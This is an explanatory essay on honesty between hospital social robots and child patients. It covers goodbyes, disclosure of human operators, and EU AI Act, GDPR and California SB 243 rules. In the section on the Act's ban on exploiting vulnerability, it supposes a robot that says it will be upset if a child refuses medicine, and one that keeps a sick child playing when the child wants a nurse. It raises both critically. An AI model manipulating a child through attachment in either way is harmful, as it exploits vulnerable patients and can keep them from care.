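There is very little evidence on how a hospital robot should say goodbye. The Mississippi interviewers thanked the child and asked about any fun plans, and then a researcher came to collect the child. A robot can end a conversation this way without pretending to be sad. "See you soon" is an odd thing to say to a patient because it suggests the child will be back in hospital.

| An adult says (illustrative) | Robot working alone | Robot with an operator |
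|---|---|---|
| To a four-year-old | "Nao is finished. We switch it off and put it in the cupboard. It isn't sad in there." | "Nao is finished. Sam made it talk, so you can wave bye-bye to Sam too." |
| To a ten-year-old | "This was your last time with Nao. It won't miss you, but it's fine if you miss it." | "Sam was doing the talking and would like to say goodbye as well." |

Saying goodbye to Sam also lets the child thank the person who comforted them. Patients who see a robot for weeks need some warning that it may become unavailable for ordinary reasons. The hospital in Calgary, for example, had to ship its MEDi robots away for maintenance and repair. Moxie's sudden shutdown is a good reason to tell children early.

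### What parents and staff need to know

Parents need the same facts as a ten-year-old. They also need to know how long the hospital keeps recordings, which companies can hear them, and that the robot may not help much. One mother in Calgary asked for the robot MEDi at a procedure, but it only added noise and confusion to a room that needed to be calm. Specialists said that some children might come to associate MEDi with pain.

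Doctors can expect too much as well. One anaesthetist took a child's less than perfect cooperation as a sign that the robot hadn't worked, although a specialist considered the procedure "a billion times better" than the child's earlier ones. Beran and colleagues advise telling staff beforehand that children react in different ways and that no approach is certain to help. Parents and nurses should also know not to say that the robot missed the child.

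Staff need to know who, if anyone, is operating the robot that day. When Henkel's team asked students about the robotic dog Therabot, they rated the benefit of such a robot highest for children, at an average of 6.3 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for adults. They also worried that it might break or that users might become too attached. Some suggested a light to show when it was recording, and others wanted limits on who could hear the recordings. A recording light is a good idea for a ward, but it doesn't show who is listening, so the robot could also carry a card reading "Sam is helping me talk today".

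Learning to operate MEDi was the hardest part for the specialists, and only four of the 13 on the team tried it in the early phase. The hospital then appointed one of them to train the others and solve problems. Staff who are still learning to operate the robot will also struggle to answer a child's questions about it, so training should cover both.

Buele, Junta-Andagana and colleagues (2026), in *Can social robots improve the hospital experience of children?*, propose a framework called CARE-R for using robots with young patients. It starts with a clinical purpose, such as reducing a child's anxiety before they get out of bed after surgery. Buele and colleagues cite a randomised trial with 84 children in Turkey in which a robot did this. Staff then follow a short, repeatable protocol under a health professional's supervision and measure whether it worked, usually putting emotional and educational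 effects first and pain second, because the evidence that robots relieve pain is less consistent. The hospital also needs the parents' consent, the child's assent, privacy protection built in from the start, infection control and trained staff.

Nobody has tested CARE-R as a whole, and Buele and colleagues don't say what a child should know before giving assent. Their first step can help, because what the child needs to know depends on the robot's purpose. If the robot is there to distract a child during a blood test, a sentence or two is enough. If it is there to find out how a child is coping, the child needs to know who will hear the answers.

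### The rules in December 2026

The most direct rule is Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act. It requires companies that supply AI systems which interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

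A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains. (AKOS is Slovenia's communications regulator.) But it left the transparency duties largely untouched, as another law firm points out in Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*

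The European Commission (2026) lists humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic pets among the systems that Article 50(1) covers. For a child patient, its guidelines imply the following:

- The notice must come no later than the first interaction, in language that suits the child's age and any disability. Pictures, videos or characters may help, and information for children should come gradually so that they remember it.
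- One notice is usually enough for adults, but reminders are likely to be necessary for children, in emotionally sensitive settings, and where users may become attached.
- The system must disclose that it is AI when someone asks about its nature or seems confused about it.
- A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is "this system uses LLMs".

The duty does not apply where it is obvious that the system is AI. AKOS's *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* says that this may be obvious with a dancing robot that has visible mechanical parts, but that a notice is essential where vulnerable groups may be present. A supplier should therefore not rely on this exception on a children's ward, even if it believes nobody could mistake NAO for anything but a machine.

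Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act binds the supplier, not the hospital. But if a robot infers a child's emotions from their face or voice, the hospital itself must inform the child, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains for organisations that use such systems. Systems developed and used only for scientific research are exempt from Article 50, but research ethics and data protection rules still apply.

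The Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability has applied since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator notes in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. It applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Somebody supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation.
3. Its aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially.
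4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects as an example of a prohibited practice. They also warn that children easily form attachments to AI agents, which makes them easier to manipulate. A robot that says it will be upset if a child refuses medicine uses such an attachment. The ban probably doesn't cover this, however manipulative it is, because taking needed medicine isn't a significant harm. A robot that kept a sick child playing when they wanted to call a nurse would come closer to being banned. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

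The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers recordings of a child's voice whether a person listens to them or software processes them. It requires organisations to explain what they collect, why, how long they keep it and which other organisations receive it. An explanation addressed to a child must be in language the child can understand. Health information has extra protection.

The voluntary British standard BS 8611 treats deception and unnecessary anthropomorphism as ethical hazards that robot designers should reduce. The engineering standard IEEE 7001, also voluntary, sets out testable levels of transparency. UNICEF's 2021 policy guidance on AI for children recommends that children know when they are interacting with AI and get an age-appropriate explanation of how it works and what happens to their information.

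California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition doesn't depend on whether the chatbot has a body, so it probably includes a robot companion that runs on a language model, but probably not MEDi when it plays songs at the tap of a tablet. An operator that knows a user is a child must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, during continuing use, remind the child at least every three hours that it isn't human. Few hospital visits last long enough for the first reminder. The law also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, though a patient on a ward needs a nurse before any such referral.

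### Whether "this is an AI" answers the child

If a child asks a robot "Can you hear me?", the reply "I'm an AI" doesn't answer the question. Not all AI systems have a microphone, and while some can recognise a four-year-old's speech, many can't. The reply also doesn't tell the child whether a nurse will ever learn what they said. A child who has heard that AI is very clever could even be misled into thinking that the robot must understand.

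The European Commission explains that Article 50(1) is meant to help people decide how far to trust a system and avoid relying on it too much. That purpose fits the child's question better than the required notice does. For a patient, "it can't call a nurse" would serve the purpose better than the word "AI". But the guidelines require suppliers to disclose only that the system is artificial, so a supplier could comply fully and still leave a child waiting for help.

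The duty fits a robot with a human operator even less well. The Commission excludes cases in which a person communicates with somebody and only uses AI as an aid, as well as simple automated replies that don't involve AI. Article 50(1) therefore probably doesn't cover a sentence that Sam types for MEDi, or a fixed script. It would also be false to say "This is an AI" about Sam's sentence, because the child is hearing a person's words.

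Systems such as Robin, which combine software with a remote operator, are a harder case. The Commission expects AI-generated answers to be disclosed as such, unless the person leading the conversation has properly reviewed and sent them. But Article 50(1) doesn't require disclosure of the human operator. A robot could truthfully announce that it is AI at the start of a visit, and a stranger could take over ten minutes later without the child knowing. In Europe, data protection law may partly fill this gap, since families should learn if the robot's maker receives what their child says. The ethical reasons for telling the child directly are stronger than any in Article 50.

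### Whether an explanation spoils the comfort

Some staff will object that this honesty ruins what makes the robot useful, which is that a frightened child can see it as a friend. The Calgary specialists' account gives the objection some support. They said that MEDi helps by forming an emotional connection with children, some of whom "fell in love" with it, and Beran and colleagues suggest that the children's pleasure may subdue their fear. Children in one of the Dutch experiments also felt less close to a robot that explained its own limits.

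But an emotional connection doesn't have to depend on a false belief. Closeness hardly changed in the Dutch school study, where an adult did the explaining, and older patients in Calgary still seemed to benefit when they controlled MEDi themselves. These results make a large loss of comfort unlikely for older children, but they come from healthy pupils and one specialist's impressions. There is no direct evidence either way for a four-year-old about to have a blood test.

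Staff can reduce the risk by choosing what to explain and when. Before the conversation starts, a child needs to know who is listening and whom to tell if something hurts, even if that makes the robot less magical. Staff can wait until the needle is out to explain whether NAO has feelings, unless the child asks sooner.
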